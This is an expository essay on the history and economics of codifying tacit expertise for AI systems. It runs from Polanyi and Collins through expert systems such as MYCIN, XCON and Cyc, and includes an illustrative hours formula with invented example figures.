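# The Labor Cost of Making Tacit Expertise Explicit for AI Systems

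## What tacit expertise is and how the labor of codifying it is counted

Tacit expertise is know-how that a skilled person uses at work but cannot fully state. For example, an insurance claims adjuster reads a file about a kitchen fire, senses that something is off and sends it to the fraud team. When a colleague asks why, the adjuster points to the date of the policy and adds that the claimant's letter "reads wrong." The policy date could be written into a rule, but before a rule could cover the letter, somebody would have to go through a pile of old letters with the adjuster and work out what "wrong" looks like.

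Since the 1960s, people have put some tacit expertise into forms that AI systems can use, such as rules, labeled examples, prompts, grading criteria and written procedures. This work is called codification, which means turning know-how into a form that others, or a machine, can use without the person present. Elicitation comes first and draws the knowledge out of the expert through interviews, observation or worked cases. Both take hours, many of them from people whose time is expensive. Foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks) seem to require much less of this work, since a paragraph of instructions can replace what once took hundreds of rules. Either the total human effort has fallen, or some of it has moved to the people who specify, grade and check what the models produce. Determining which requires counting the hours and having some idea of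 what an expert can put into words at all.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he wrote that "there are things that we know but cannot tell," and took skills as the clearest case. A cyclist can know how to ride without being able to say how she keeps her balance. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he gave the idea its familiar wording, that we can know more than we can tell, and added that people can pick out a face they know among a million but usually cannot say how.

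Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* retells his example of a carpenter driving a nail. The carpenter focuses on the nail and is aware of the hammer only in a subsidiary way, as the thing that guides his hand. Similarly, an interviewer who asks the adjuster about the wording of letters is asking about something the adjuster is aware of only in a subsidiary way. Polanyi also held that no knowledge is wholly explicit, because words, formulas and maps mean nothing without a reader's tacit grasp of how to use them.

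Gilbert Ryle had already made a related distinction in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. He was attacking the view that skill is ultimately knowledge of truths. His best-known argument is a regress, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out in several versions. Suppose that to act intelligently, a person must first consider a proposition about how to act. Considering a proposition can itself be done well or badly. An insurance adjuster who has memorized forty signs of fraud, for example, still has to pick the one that applies to the case. If that also required considering a proposition first, the second proposition would require a third, and so on, and nobody would ever act.

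Ryle also wrote that "truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated." Inculcation is gradual, so the difference matters to anyone counting hours of labor.

Later philosophers have disputed the regress. Carl Ginet pointed out that a person leaving a room acts on the knowledge that turning the knob opens the door without formulating that thought, so the regress need not start. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how to do something is just knowing a fact, namely that a particular way of acting is a way to do it. One objection is that an instructor can point at a swimmer and truthfully tell a novice, "that is a way you could swim too." The novice then knows a truth about how to swim but still cannot swim. Defenders often answer that the swimmer must know this truth under a "practical mode of presentation," which critics find obscure. The dispute has limited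 bearing on the cost of codification, because on either account hearing the true sentence does not give the novice the skill.

### Which parts an interview can reach

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, offers more help in deciding whether ten more hours of interviews would be worth it than Polanyi or Ryle, who offer little. His first published paper, in 1974, described how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, and he spent decades afterwards working out what they had been learning from one another. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he defends dividing tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds.

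Relational tacit knowledge consists of things people could describe if someone put in the effort, according to the book's summary at Chicago Reference. Collins says it is tacit "for no deep reason": someone is keeping a secret, or does not realize what the other person needs to be told. Hours spent interviewing do draw out this kind of knowledge, though Collins adds that it emerges a bit at a time.

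Much of the knowledge that AI systems lack inside organizations appears to be relational. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (Li and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service policy of empathizing with an upset customer before discussing a solution. Staff remember a customer who wanted a refund figure and grew angrier with each expression of sympathy. This exception is easy to state, but the policy omits it, so a model that follows the policy will repeat the mistake. To find such exceptions, Li and Zhao pair each rule with a concrete failure and look for the one variable that changed, which in this case was whether the customer needed acknowledgment or a remedy.

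Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collins thinks it can be made explicit in principle, but the rider is a poor source for it. The way to make it explicit is to measure and record what the body does, so extra interviews add little.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals have it by taking part. In Collins's example, much of a master baker's work can be mechanized, but not the judgment of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that standard belongs to the people who make and eat bread. Similarly, a martial artist could win by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat, but it would not be a right move. Collins holds that nobody can make collective tacit knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee," though he says he does not mean this as a prophecy.

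For the adjuster, what counts as an odd letter depends on how people currently write to insurers and on how much suspicion the company and the courts will tolerate. An interview can record that standard as it stood on one day, but someone who still belongs to the community has to notice when it changes, so the labor of codifying this kind of knowledge recurs. Collins's limit may have moved since he published the book, because large language models, which came later, learn a good deal of a community's usage from its writing without interviews.

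In practice the three kinds mostly occur together, and Collins points out that they feel alike to the person who lacks them. When an expert goes silent for a long time, an interviewer therefore cannot easily tell whether the expert has forgotten to mention something or cannot put it into words.

### What codification costs, and who chooses to pay

Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, presented a "skeptical economist's guide" to tacit knowledge. They argued that colleagues had begun to treat all unwritten knowledge as impossible to write down. As Kimble describes their scheme, they separate knowledge that people have already articulated, knowledge that somebody could articulate but nobody has, and knowledge that nobody can articulate. They set the third kind aside as "not very interesting" and concentrate on the second, where they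 argue that "the choices will depend on the perceived costs and benefits."

The main labor comes at the start, when a group builds what Cowan and colleagues call a codebook, an authorized dictionary that lets members read one another's records. Building one from nothing takes a conceptual framework, then a language to describe it, and then the writing. Cowan and Foray (1997), in *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge*, had earlier named the same stages model building, language creation and the writing of messages, and judged that new technology was generally lowering the cost of codification. In the adjuster's office, people would have to agree on what sorts of oddity a letter can have, and name them, before anyone could write a rule. This takes more work when experts disagree. Builders of early expert systems knew this stage as the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck."

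Reusing codified knowledge is cheap compared with codifying it. David and Foray (2001), in *Economic Fundamentals of the Knowledge Society*, observe that copying information costs next to nothing, while reproducing knowledge has long required a master and an apprentice. They also note that written records have limits. A recipe only partly replaces an absent grandmother, and a manual does not give a technician the knowledge of how to run a machine, though it makes that knowledge cheaper to acquire. The manual may be nearly enough for a trained technician using a standard machine, but pilots and surgeons also need simulators and practice.

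The codebook also needs maintenance, since each new entry relies on the existing ones and may change them. Kimble reports a distinction from the economists Patrick Cohendet and Edward Steinmueller. Investment in a codebook should bring increasing returns when the subject is stable, such as a physical process, but returns are more likely to stay constant when the subject rests on shifting social interaction. This distinction fits Collins's division fairly well, with collective knowledge as the kind that is expensive to codify.

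Incentives can keep people from writing down knowledge they could put into words. A firm that documents what makes it good at something makes that skill easier to copy. Inside a firm, a private vocabulary can give power to the group that uses it. Agreement can also leave knowledge unwritten, without anyone meaning to withhold it. In the scheme of Cowan and colleagues, a group with no disputes has little reason to demand a written procedure, so smooth-running teams may have the least on paper.

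Critics of this approach draw on Ryle. Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, argue that any discussion of codification must separate knowledge about the world (know-what) from skill (know-how). Paul Duguid raised a version of Ryle's regress, in which a message needs a codebook to explain it and the codebook needs explaining too. These objections suggest that the fixed cost of codification seldom covers the whole skill and that people will go on supplying the rest while the system is in use, though they do not show that codification is a waste of money.

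The economist David Autor has used Polanyi to explain which tasks computers took over. In the lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he describes a traditional computer as a machine that follows rules and so carries out codifiable, "routine" tasks. He reproduces William Nordhaus's estimate that by 2006 computation had become cheaper than manual calculation by a factor of about 7 × 10¹³. This gave employers a strong incentive to computerize work whose steps a programmer could write down, such as payroll. They could not do the same with work that people do well without being able to explain the steps, an obstacle Autor had earlier named Polanyi's paradox.

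In the 2026 slides he uses the same sentence of Polanyi's differently, to distinguish AI from traditional computing. People often acquire tacit knowledge through immersion and practice, and a system that learns from examples no longer needs someone to state the rule. But people still have to produce the examples, say what they want and judge the results.

### Counting the hours

A simple formula makes it possible to compare systems from different decades:

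**H = S + U×t + n×c**

H is total human hours. S is set-up effort, the hours people spend codifying knowledge before the system goes into use, through interviews, rule writing, labeling, prompt writing, or drafting a rubric (a list of weighted criteria for scoring outputs). U is upkeep, the hours per year people spend keeping the codified knowledge correct, and t is the number of years in use. The number of outputs over the whole period is n, and c is checking effort, the average hours people spend on review and correction per output. If staff review one output in ten and spend half an hour on each review, c is 0.05.

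In these terms, the classic economics of codification describes a large S, a moderate U and a c close to zero. Dividing H by n shows why c matters so much. Over a fixed period, set-up and upkeep per output fall as the number of outputs grows, while c stays the same.

Suppose an insurer wants a system that flags suspicious claims, and expects 2,000 files a year for three years. It could have specialists interview its adjusters and write rules, or it could give a foundation model a page of instructions and some past cases. The figures here are invented.

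| Hours over three years | Rule system | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up (S) | 400 | 40 |
| Upkeep (U×t) | 300 (100 a year) | 150 (50 a year) |
| Checking (n×c), 6,000 files | 600 (6 minutes each) | 1,500 (15 minutes each) |
| Total (H) | 1,300 | 1,690 |

Compared with the rules, the model cuts set-up time by 90 percent but raises total hours by 30 percent. The insurer saves 360 hours before the first file arrives, then spends 250 more hours a year, so the saving is gone after about 17 months. The result depends heavily on checking time. At 11 minutes a file the two systems take about the same number of hours, and at 6 minutes the model takes only 790 hours.

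Effort is *reduced* when H falls at equal quality. It is *shifted* when S falls while n×c rises, or when the hours move to other people. Both can happen at once. At 10 minutes a file, the insurer's total drops to 1,190 hours, and checking makes up a larger share of it. An organization usually counts only its own staff, so it can miss hours that move to other people. If a model developer paid contractors to grade thousands of answers about insurance, those hours are part of the human effort behind the system, but the insurer's S doesn't include them.

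H also excludes wages. If set-up and upkeep cost $100 an hour and checking costs $30, the rule system costs $88,000 and the prompted model $64,000, so the prompted model is cheaper even though it takes more hours. H doesn't include the work the expert misses either. An hour of interviews counts as one hour no matter which claims are delayed, and the best adjuster usually has the most urgent files. Quality has to be measured separately, because a system that misses more fraud can easily take fewer hours.

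Knowledge that nobody captures is harder to account for, because it adds nothing to S and its absence may go unnoticed until an experienced person leaves. Kimble cites Xerox, whose early knowledge-management efforts recorded how the company thought its work should be done but not what employees had learned in practice, which later proved vital. Omitting this knowledge would have made the project look cheaper in a count of hours.

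## Interviewing experts and writing rules, 1965 to 1985

The builders of expert systems were the first people to do a large amount of up-front work to get tacit expertise into a computer. An expert system is a program for problems that normally require a trained specialist, such as choosing an antibiotic or finding the fault in a machine. A group at Stanford University began one of the earliest, DENDRAL, in the second half of the 1960s. It worked out the structure of molecules from the readings of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules apart and measures the mass of the pieces.

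### Rules and the program that applies them

*An Overview of Expert Systems* (Gevarter, 1982), a US National Bureau of Standards report, divides an expert system into three parts. The knowledge base holds facts and rules of thumb, usually in if-then form. The inference program picks out the rules that fit the case and chains them together, so that the conclusion of one rule can satisfy a condition of another. The working memory stores the data and the conclusions so far. Ordinary programs mix knowledge with the instructions for using it, which makes them awkward to change. In an expert system, ideally, someone can change the program's behavior by adding or deleting a rule.

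The Stanford group began separating knowledge from program code to avoid a nuisance. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by builders of DENDRAL and of a later system called MYCIN, describes how the atomic weight of carbon was at first written into the code, so a programmer had to edit the code whenever a new element or isotope came up. After the group moved such facts into a table, adding one was trivial.

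MYCIN, which dates from the early 1970s, advised doctors on treating bacterial infections such as meningitis. One of its rules covers microbes grown from a patient's blood. If the microbe is rod-shaped, is Gram-negative in a standard staining test, lives without oxygen and seems to have entered the body through the gut, it is probably *Bacteroides*, with a certainty of 0.9.

The inference program used such rules backward. To identify a microbe, it gathered the rules whose conclusions named one, then checked their conditions by applying further rules or asking the doctor.

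A person supplied the certainty of 0.9 by typing 9 when the routine for entering new rules prompted for a number from 1 to 10. Specialists do not normally attach numbers to their hunches, and the Stanford group found that some wanted to see similar rules first, to judge whether the new evidence was stronger or weaker than the old. Choosing the number therefore took extra work even when an expert could state the rule easily.

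### How knowledge acquisition became the bottleneck

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and a pioneer of the field, argued that an expert system performs well mainly because its knowledge base is large and good. If so, better reasoning methods or faster machines help only a little, and progress depends on how quickly people can fill the knowledge base. By 1982, according to Gevarter, Feigenbaum was calling knowledge acquisition the critical bottleneck of artificial intelligence as a whole. Knowledge acquisition includes eliciting what the expert knows, organizing it, and entering it into the program.

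Most of this work relied on a knowledge engineer, a specialist who interviewed experts and wrote what they knew as rules. The engineer knew far less about the subject than the expert, so misunderstandings were inevitable. *Knowledge Engineering* adds that the vocabulary experts use with a novice is probably too crude for solving hard problems. The engineer therefore had to learn enough of the subject to get beyond the simplified account that experts gave outsiders.

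Experts also find the interviews hard, according to Vlaanderen (1990) in *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Expert Systems*, because they rarely have to describe their work to someone who knows nothing about it. They take a great deal for granted with colleagues and even with students, but a new knowledge base is empty. Much of what they know comes to mind only when someone asks about it directly or when they are in the middle of the task. Vlaanderen adds that acquiring this knowledge efficiently became a practical problem in the 1980s, when companies began to build expert systems. In university projects, the expert had usually been a member of the team, and there was little time pressure.

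### From test cases to a prototype

In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) advise knowledge engineers, drawing on their own work at Xerox and on projects elsewhere. They begin with the choice of task, which should take an expert an hour or two. Simpler software can probably handle a task of a few minutes, and a task of more than a few hours usually requires too much knowledge. They turned down a request for a system to design device controllers because each controller had its own requirements and little could be reused.

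The engineers then collect five to ten test cases and watch an expert solve some of them, because an expert's general description of the job can differ from what the expert does. With the insurance adjuster, they would bring a handful of old claim files and watch the adjuster read them, instead of asking how to spot fraud.

Next the engineers write down what they believe the expert is doing, in a semiformal language between English and code. To test this account by hand, an engineer takes one of the cases and follows the written steps literally, as a computer would, while the expert watches. The expert soon notices missing or incorrect steps, and at first every case exposes an important omission. Over several rounds, the engineers make the terms more precise and add exceptions to the simple rules.

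Bobrow and colleagues recommend working with a single expert up to this point, and then bringing in others to solve the same cases. This helps separate the field's methods from one person's habits. Schlumberger, a company that analyzes oil wells, relied on one expert for the original knowledge base of its Dipmeter Advisor. The system interpreted readings from the dipmeter, an instrument that measures the tilt of the rock layers around a borehole. A feasibility study began in 1978 and the first prototype was ready in 1980. Well into development, the team learned that this expert's style was very different from that of a number of others in the field. Sessions with several experts would have taken more hours at the start, but the team would have learned this before building on one person's approach.

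Pride, a system that Xerox began in 1984, helped engineers design paper transports, the rollers and belts that carry sheets through a copier. The project needed several experts because no single engineer knew the whole job. Some engineers specialized in pinch rollers and others in belts or vacuum transports. Some could produce a plausible design but could not analyze whether it would meet the requirements, while others mostly analyzed their colleagues' designs. The project therefore had two consulting experts, one in design and one in analysis.

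Before anyone wrote code, the Pride team had a "design knowledge document" of more than 20 closely typed pages, with over 100 pages of appendixes. It laid out the stages of a design, how they depended on one another, and the rules and constraints at each stage. One constraint was that an idler roller must be at least 1.2 times as wide as the roller driving it. The experts passed the document around and corrected it. Then the knowledge engineers designed new transports using only what was in the document, and so discovered knowledge that the experts had been applying without mentioning it.

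The document is a good example of what Cowan and colleagues call a codebook. Such a document can also be valuable without the program. A member of the Dipmeter Advisor project reported that the written collection of rules, figures and justifications was one of the project's most useful products.

The team builds a prototype only after this, and it should expect to throw away nearly all of the code. Nobody can fully specify an expert system in advance, because many problems show up only when the program runs. The team usually builds a second version, and sometimes a third. Friendly users then try the system, and their reactions can change the project's purpose.

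Once the MYCIN group had a satisfactory framework, the work settled into a loop. The expert proposed a rule, the knowledge engineer entered it and reran old cases to see whether anything had broken, and the two discussed any problems. The expert then tried new cases until another fault appeared. The builders considered this too slow and sped it up with a library of test cases that ran overnight. *Knowledge Engineering* also notes that much of the time, especially in the early years, went into changing the program's code so that it could handle new kinds of knowledge.

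The experts were expensive. DENDRAL drew on Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist with a Nobel Prize, and Carl Djerassi, a leading authority on mass spectrometry, as well as several professional chemists for the daily work. Textbooks could not replace them. According to Bobrow and colleagues, chemistry books of the time gave examples of how to interpret a mass spectrum but no systematic way to list every molecule that might have produced it. The DENDRAL team had to develop new mathematics for that, so part of the set-up effort went into working out knowledge that no expert yet had.

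### How many person-years a system took

Published estimates of this labor differ by a factor of about 200. Gevarter estimated that the early systems took 20 to 50 person-years each. By 1982, simple trial versions reportedly took as little as 3 person-months, while a complex system could still take 10 person-years. He thought development time was converging toward 5 person-years, with teams of two to five people.

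A few years later, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins reported much lower figures in *Expert systems in UK business*. They visited British companies and suppliers, including British Telecom, Shell and Unilever, and found a typical range of 3 person-months to 2 person-years before maintenance. The conversion to hours below assumes a 2,000-hour working year.

| Kind of system | Reported effort | Approximate hours |
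|---|---|---|
| Early research systems | 20 to 50 person-years | 40,000 to 100,000 |
| Complex system, 1982 | up to 10 person-years | up to 20,000 |
| Expected norm, 1982 | 5 person-years | 10,000 |
| UK business systems, mid-1980s | 3 person-months to 2 person-years | 500 to 4,000 |
| Simple trial version, 1982 | 3 person-months | 500 |

Scope explains much of the variation in labor between systems. Hayes-Roth's *Knowledge-Based Expert Systems* gives rough figures from about 1984 for how many rules a system needs: 50 for an interesting demonstration, about 250 for a convincing one, 500 to 1,000 for expert performance in a narrow area, and about 10,000 for expertise in a whole profession. British companies mostly built systems near the bottom of this scale. Shadbolt's *Expert systems* (1989) quotes a description of the typical UK product as a fault-finding system for one piece of specialized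 hardware, with fewer than 100 rules, running on a personal computer. Such a system is hardly comparable to DENDRAL, which was developed over some 15 years.

Reusable software also reduced the labor required. The Stanford group removed everything about infections from MYCIN and kept the inference program, the handling of certainty and the explanation facility. They called the result EMYCIN, for "essential MYCIN." It was an early expert system shell, which is an expert system without its knowledge base. Anyone whose problem resembled diagnosis could now enter rules without writing the underlying software, and British suppliers were soon selling cheap shells for personal computers. A shell removed much of the programming that had taken up the early years of MYCIN, but someone still had to interview the expert.

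Hayes-Roth estimated that engineering hours per rule had halved about every two years over 15 years because of better tools and growing experience, which would be a roughly 180-fold fall. He worked for Teknowledge, a company that sold such tools, and his estimate treats all rules as equal, so it is better evidence that the hours fell than of how far they fell. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins warn that rule counts can mislead because the definition of a rule varies between expert-system shells.

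The remaining differences come from what people counted, and the project reports in the British survey show how much this matters. British Telecom built a system to help apprentices repair circuit boards from office telephones. The expert spent less than 10 days on it, including time trying out the system. The main knowledge engineer, who had never built an expert system before, spent 14 weeks, and a second engineer helped with the interviews for less than 4 days. The total is at most about 670 hours for 270 rules, or about two and a half hours per rule.

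The consultants Coopers & Lybrand produced 8,000 rules in 3 person-months, or under four minutes per rule, for the government department that reviewed regional health authorities. But committees of doctors, economists and others had started on the problem about three years earlier. They had already picked out 450 performance indicators, and there were paper flowcharts of the combinations worth noticing. The conceptual work was largely finished when the consultants started, so the 3 person-months don't include it.

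The estimates also mostly omit the time spent training knowledge engineers. Gevarter says that it took one to two years to turn an engineer or computer scientist into one. For a company that wanted a single system requiring 3 person-months of work, training would have taken four to eight times as long as building the system. British companies tended to train people on live projects instead, so their project figures include some of the learning, as the 14 weeks at British Telecom must have done. Trained people were also scarce. Hayes-Roth estimated that the United States had about 150 knowledge engineers in 1984, plus 40 senior ones and 300 trainees.

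These totals also include a great deal that was never in an expert's head. Bobrow and colleagues broke down the memory that the Dipmeter Advisor occupied:

| Part of the Dipmeter Advisor | Share of memory |
|---|---|
| User interface | 42% |
| Knowledge base | 22% |
| Support environment | 15% |
| Detecting features in the signal | 13% |
| Inference program | 8% |

The explicit knowledge took up less than a quarter of the memory in Schlumberger's program. Memory is only a loose guide to labor, since one line of a rule may take a week of argument while a page of display code may take an afternoon. But Bobrow and colleagues list the interface among the most time-consuming stages of any project, and say that it accounted for a third to a half of the code in other systems they knew, including Pride. Schlumberger's analysts were used to long rolls of paper tacked to their office walls, and the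 program had to let them move through the data at least as easily. Person-year estimates for expert systems therefore include the labor of building ordinary software.

### Letting experts enter the rules themselves

One remedy was to leave the engineer out, if the conversation between expert and engineer was the slow part. Randall Davis tried this at Stanford in the 1970s with TEIRESIAS, a program that helped a specialist correct and extend MYCIN's rules directly.

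TEIRESIAS let doctors add to MYCIN's rules by correcting its mistakes. A doctor who disagreed with MYCIN's result on a case traced the reasoning back to the faulty or missing rule, then entered a correction in restricted English. TEIRESIAS compared the correction with a model of the existing rules on the same subject, which it had built by analyzing the whole rule set. If those rules usually included a condition that the new one lacked, the program could suggest adding it. This approach made good use of the expert's time, because saying what is wrong with one conclusion is easier than reciting everything one knows about infections.

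The infectious disease specialists who worked with the group never used the complete program routinely. The builders still considered the experiment a success, and they moved much of TEIRESIAS into EMYCIN. Nwana, Paton and colleagues (1991), in *Facilitating the Development of Knowledge Based Systems*, attribute the lack of use largely to what the program required of doctors. To write a good rule, doctors had to understand how MYCIN stored its knowledge and what the inference program would do with it, so they still had to do part of the engineer's job. The group had hoped that experts could ignore these details and write each rule without looking at the others, but *Knowledge Engineering* acknowledges that both assumptions needed qualifying.

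A later Stanford program, OPAL, was more successful because it required less of the experts who used it. Cancer specialists used it to describe new chemotherapy plans for an advisory system called ONCOCIN. They filled in forms and drew flowcharts on the screen, and even doctors with little computing experience could do this. The forms already contained the concepts of the field, such as drugs, laboratory tests and toxic reactions. Someone had to work out those concepts first, so OPAL saved labor on each additional treatment plan but would hardly have been worth building for just one.

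Experts could sometimes build a system with a plain shell if the knowledge was already partly written down. At Rolls-Royce, an engineer with no detailed knowledge of computers was turning the manual for choosing gas turbine tests into an expert system, with only occasional help from a knowledge engineer. When d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins described the project, he had a working prototype for one module.

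### The case against the bottleneck

By the late 1980s some people doubted that acquiring knowledge was as hard as the literature claimed. In 1988 J. Cullen and A. Bryman raised this doubt in the title of their article, *The Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck: Time for Reassessment?* Much of the evidence for a reassessment comes from British business, where teams were finishing small systems in months.

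The bluntest critic was d'Agapeyeff, in *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*. His company, Expertech, sold an expert-system shell, and its staff had experience of about 2,000 knowledge bases. He could not see where the idea of the inarticulate, easily bored expert came from, since his colleagues seldom met one. He said experts talk readily as long as somebody prompts them with a running program. When the program makes a mistake, the expert says what is wrong, the engineer changes the rule on the spot, and they run it again.

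This kind of prompting does reach unwritten knowledge. A bank wanted a program on the legal formalities for small estates, which are lighter below £5,000. A conventional program would apply that limit exactly, but an expert would treat an estate of £5,200 much like one below the limit. In Collins's terms, this is relational knowledge. The method can still miss things, and one engineer first heard of "blue widgets" from a chance remark late in a project. D'Agapeyeff also grants that some know-how is too intangible to program, and says the planners should then change the project.

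In their British survey, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins acknowledge that eliciting expertise was easy for simple business systems because companies avoided projects where it would have been hard. Their sample was also not meant to be representative. American builders filtered their projects too. Hayes-Roth's recipe includes choosing problems that an expert can solve over the telephone and ruling out those where experts disagree about the answer. The telephone test excludes most skills that depend on sight or touch. Low effort figures from projects chosen this way cannot show that tacit expertise in general takes little labor to codify.

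Nwana and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which UK developers said that getting experts to talk was not a problem, but that organizing what they said and representing it in the program was. This is consistent with Gevarter's earlier view that the initial structuring of the subject was the hardest part of knowledge acquisition. The critics have a good case against the idea that it was hard to get experts to talk, but a weaker one against the wider claim that knowledge acquisition was difficult.

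A bottleneck also doesn't have to be the task that takes the most hours. At the chemical company ICI, a system for diagnosing faults in a coating plant took about four months of a knowledge engineer's time and one month of the expert's, but the expert's schedule allowed only two one-day sessions a month. At that rate, ten days of interviews would take five months, even with more engineers.

Some companies reduced the labor by leaving the final judgments to a person. An expert at British Gas used to spend half a day predicting how long the tubing in a new gas well would resist corrosion. An expert system cut this to a few minutes. The company had the expert run the program instead of giving it to the design teams. He allowed for the limits of its model and added his own judgment before passing on the answer.

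## Keeping rule systems current and encoding common sense, 1985 to 2010

Most person-year estimates for expert systems cover only the work up to the first usable version. After that, people still have to correct the rules and add new ones as the subject changes. One of the best-known records of this upkeep comes from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer that used a rule system in its factories throughout the 1980s.

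### R1/XCON at Digital Equipment

DEC let customers choose the individual components of their VAX-11 computers. Some orders included incompatible parts or left out essential ones, so technical editors checked each order and wrote instructions for assembling the machine. The editors could not keep up, and DEC had repeatedly failed to automate the job.

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University visited DEC in December 1978. DEC was not ready to pay for a full system, so he offered to build a simple prototype within a few months. He called the program R1, and DEC later renamed it XCON. It added any parts missing from an order, then worked out where each component should go in the cabinets.

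The early work resembled other expert-system projects of the time. According to KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an unsigned history that draws on McDermott's papers, the first version handled simple orders and failed on complex ones. The experts often could not list the exceptions when asked, but they recognized a bad layout when the program printed one. In late 1979 six experts spent one to two hours checking the program's output for each of 50 orders, and the developers corrected the rules before the factory began to rely on them.

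DEC then had to learn to maintain the system the university had delivered. Polit, who describes the handover from inside the company in *R1 And Beyond*, reports that most members of the new maintenance group were engineers with no background in AI, and that none of them knew the language in which McDermott's team had written the rules. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain XCON themselves, and by then it had grown by a third.

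It went on growing, as DEC brought out new products and extended the program to more of its computers:

| Date | Rules in XCON | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 (demonstration) | about 250 | KubeDojo |
| 1980 (delivery to DEC) | about 750 | Polit |
| About a year later | about 1,000 | Polit |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 | KubeDojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* |

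People also had to revise existing rules, and the rule count doesn't include that work. Soloway and colleagues report that about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year. Those roughly 3,100 rules were four times as many as the whole system contained when DEC received it.

This gives a rough value for U, the yearly upkeep. If each change took one hour, including discussion and testing, U would be 3,100 hours, or about one and a half full-time jobs. If each change took two and a half hours, the time British Telecom spent per rule on its much smaller system for repairing circuit boards, U would be 7,750 hours, or nearly four jobs. Both figures leave out the work of updating the descriptions of individual components, of which there were 5,500 by November 1983, according to KubeDojo.

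XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, according to Middlesex University's lecture page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. At an average of about 12,000 orders a year, upkeep comes to 15 to 40 minutes per order. The same page gives XCON's accuracy as 95 to 98 percent, so 1,600 to 4,000 of the 80,000 orders contained a mistake that somebody had to find and fix. Some of the technical editors who had configured orders by hand moved into this work, reviewing the program's output and reporting missing rules.

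The Middlesex page also reports claims that XCON saved about $25 million a year. If that is even roughly right, DEC could easily afford the upkeep, since fifty maintainers at $100,000 each would have used a fifth of the savings.

Training maintainers added to the cost. DEC had the same problem with XSEL, a companion program that helped sales staff put orders together, because the people maintaining XCON had no time for a second system. It set up a formal training program in which each trainee took a fourteen-week course and then spent nine months as an apprentice. DEC therefore paid each maintainer for about a year before they could work alone. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and warned that a system nobody updates soon becomes obsolete.

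Adding staff did not fully solve the problem. By 1987 XCON was becoming harder to change, though it still performed well. A rule that looks correct by itself can interfere with others, and no maintainer can keep track of every possible interaction among thousands of rules. DEC designed a new rule language called RIME, mainly to make maintenance easier, and began to rewrite XCON in it.

Few companies had an upkeep problem on this scale. According to *AI memories*, Software Memories' recollections of the expert-system business, only a few systems ever reached thousands of rules. DEC's products also changed unusually fast. A system that applied a stable regulation would have needed far fewer corrections, which fits Cohendet and Steinmueller's distinction between stable and shifting subjects.

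### Cyc and the rules everyone knows

Most expert systems were brittle. They worked within a narrow subject but could fail absurdly just outside it. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist, thought this was because they lacked common sense. To supply it, he began a project called Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium funded by American companies.

Lenat explained his reasoning at a meeting of expert-system pioneers, transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018). He wanted the knowledge that an encyclopedia's writer takes for granted, rather than the facts people look up in it. For example, someone wearing a shirt probably owns it and therefore owns its buttons. People also sleep lying down, usually at night, and dislike being woken. When the moderator asked whether this was tacit understanding, Lenat agreed. In Collins's terms, most of it is relational tacit knowledge, because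 people could state it but don't think to.

To estimate how much common sense there was to encode, Lenat brought a group together at Stanford in 1983. Allen Newell based his estimate on how many concepts a child could commit to long-term memory by about age ten, Marvin Minsky on the number of words in a dictionary, and Alan Kay on the number of articles in an encyclopedia. All three estimated about a million rules, and Lenat expected to finish in less than ten years. By 2018 Cyc had about 25 million rules covering one and a half million terms, and Lenat was still working on it. He conceded that the group might never have started had it known how big the job was.

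Cyc's staff wrote the rules by introspection. They took a piece of text, such as an advertisement or an encyclopedia article, and asked what its author had assumed readers already knew. If a text said that Fred could not fit a package into a suitcase because "it" was too big, readers would know that "it" meant the package, since big things do not fit inside small ones. Someone at Cyc would write that knowledge as a general rule in formal logic.

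Lenat needed a far more expressive logic than MYCIN's if-then rules. He reluctantly gave up the simpler notation he started with because people's real rules depend on words such as "every," "not" and "believes." Philosophers already knew this kind of logic. The company found it cheaper and easier to teach them the rest of the job than to hire and keep computer scientists, so most of its 65 employees had doctorates in philosophy.

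Such a large rule base could not be entirely consistent. Cyc's builders divided it into contexts. The rules within a context agreed with each other but could contradict rules in another context. A rule about vampires could stay in a context for fiction, for instance. This made reasoning faster, and it presumably saved labor too, since a person adding a rule did not have to reconcile it with 25 million others. Cyc also needed about 1,100 small reasoning programs, each for one kind of problem, such as balancing chemical equations. The general-purpose reasoner was so slow that the team eventually switched it off.

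Lenat put the total cost at about $200 million. Cyc spent $40 million to $50 million of that during its ten years at MCC, and the rest after 1994, when it moved to a separate company, Cycorp. If a person-year cost between $100,000 and $200,000 over that period, the money paid for 1,000 to 2,000 person-years, or 2 to 4 million hours. That averages five to ten minutes per rule, even with all the software and customer work included. This is far less than British Telecom's two and a half hours per rule, but a Cyc rule was often a single plain fact, and the people writing it could consult their own common sense instead of waiting for an expert.

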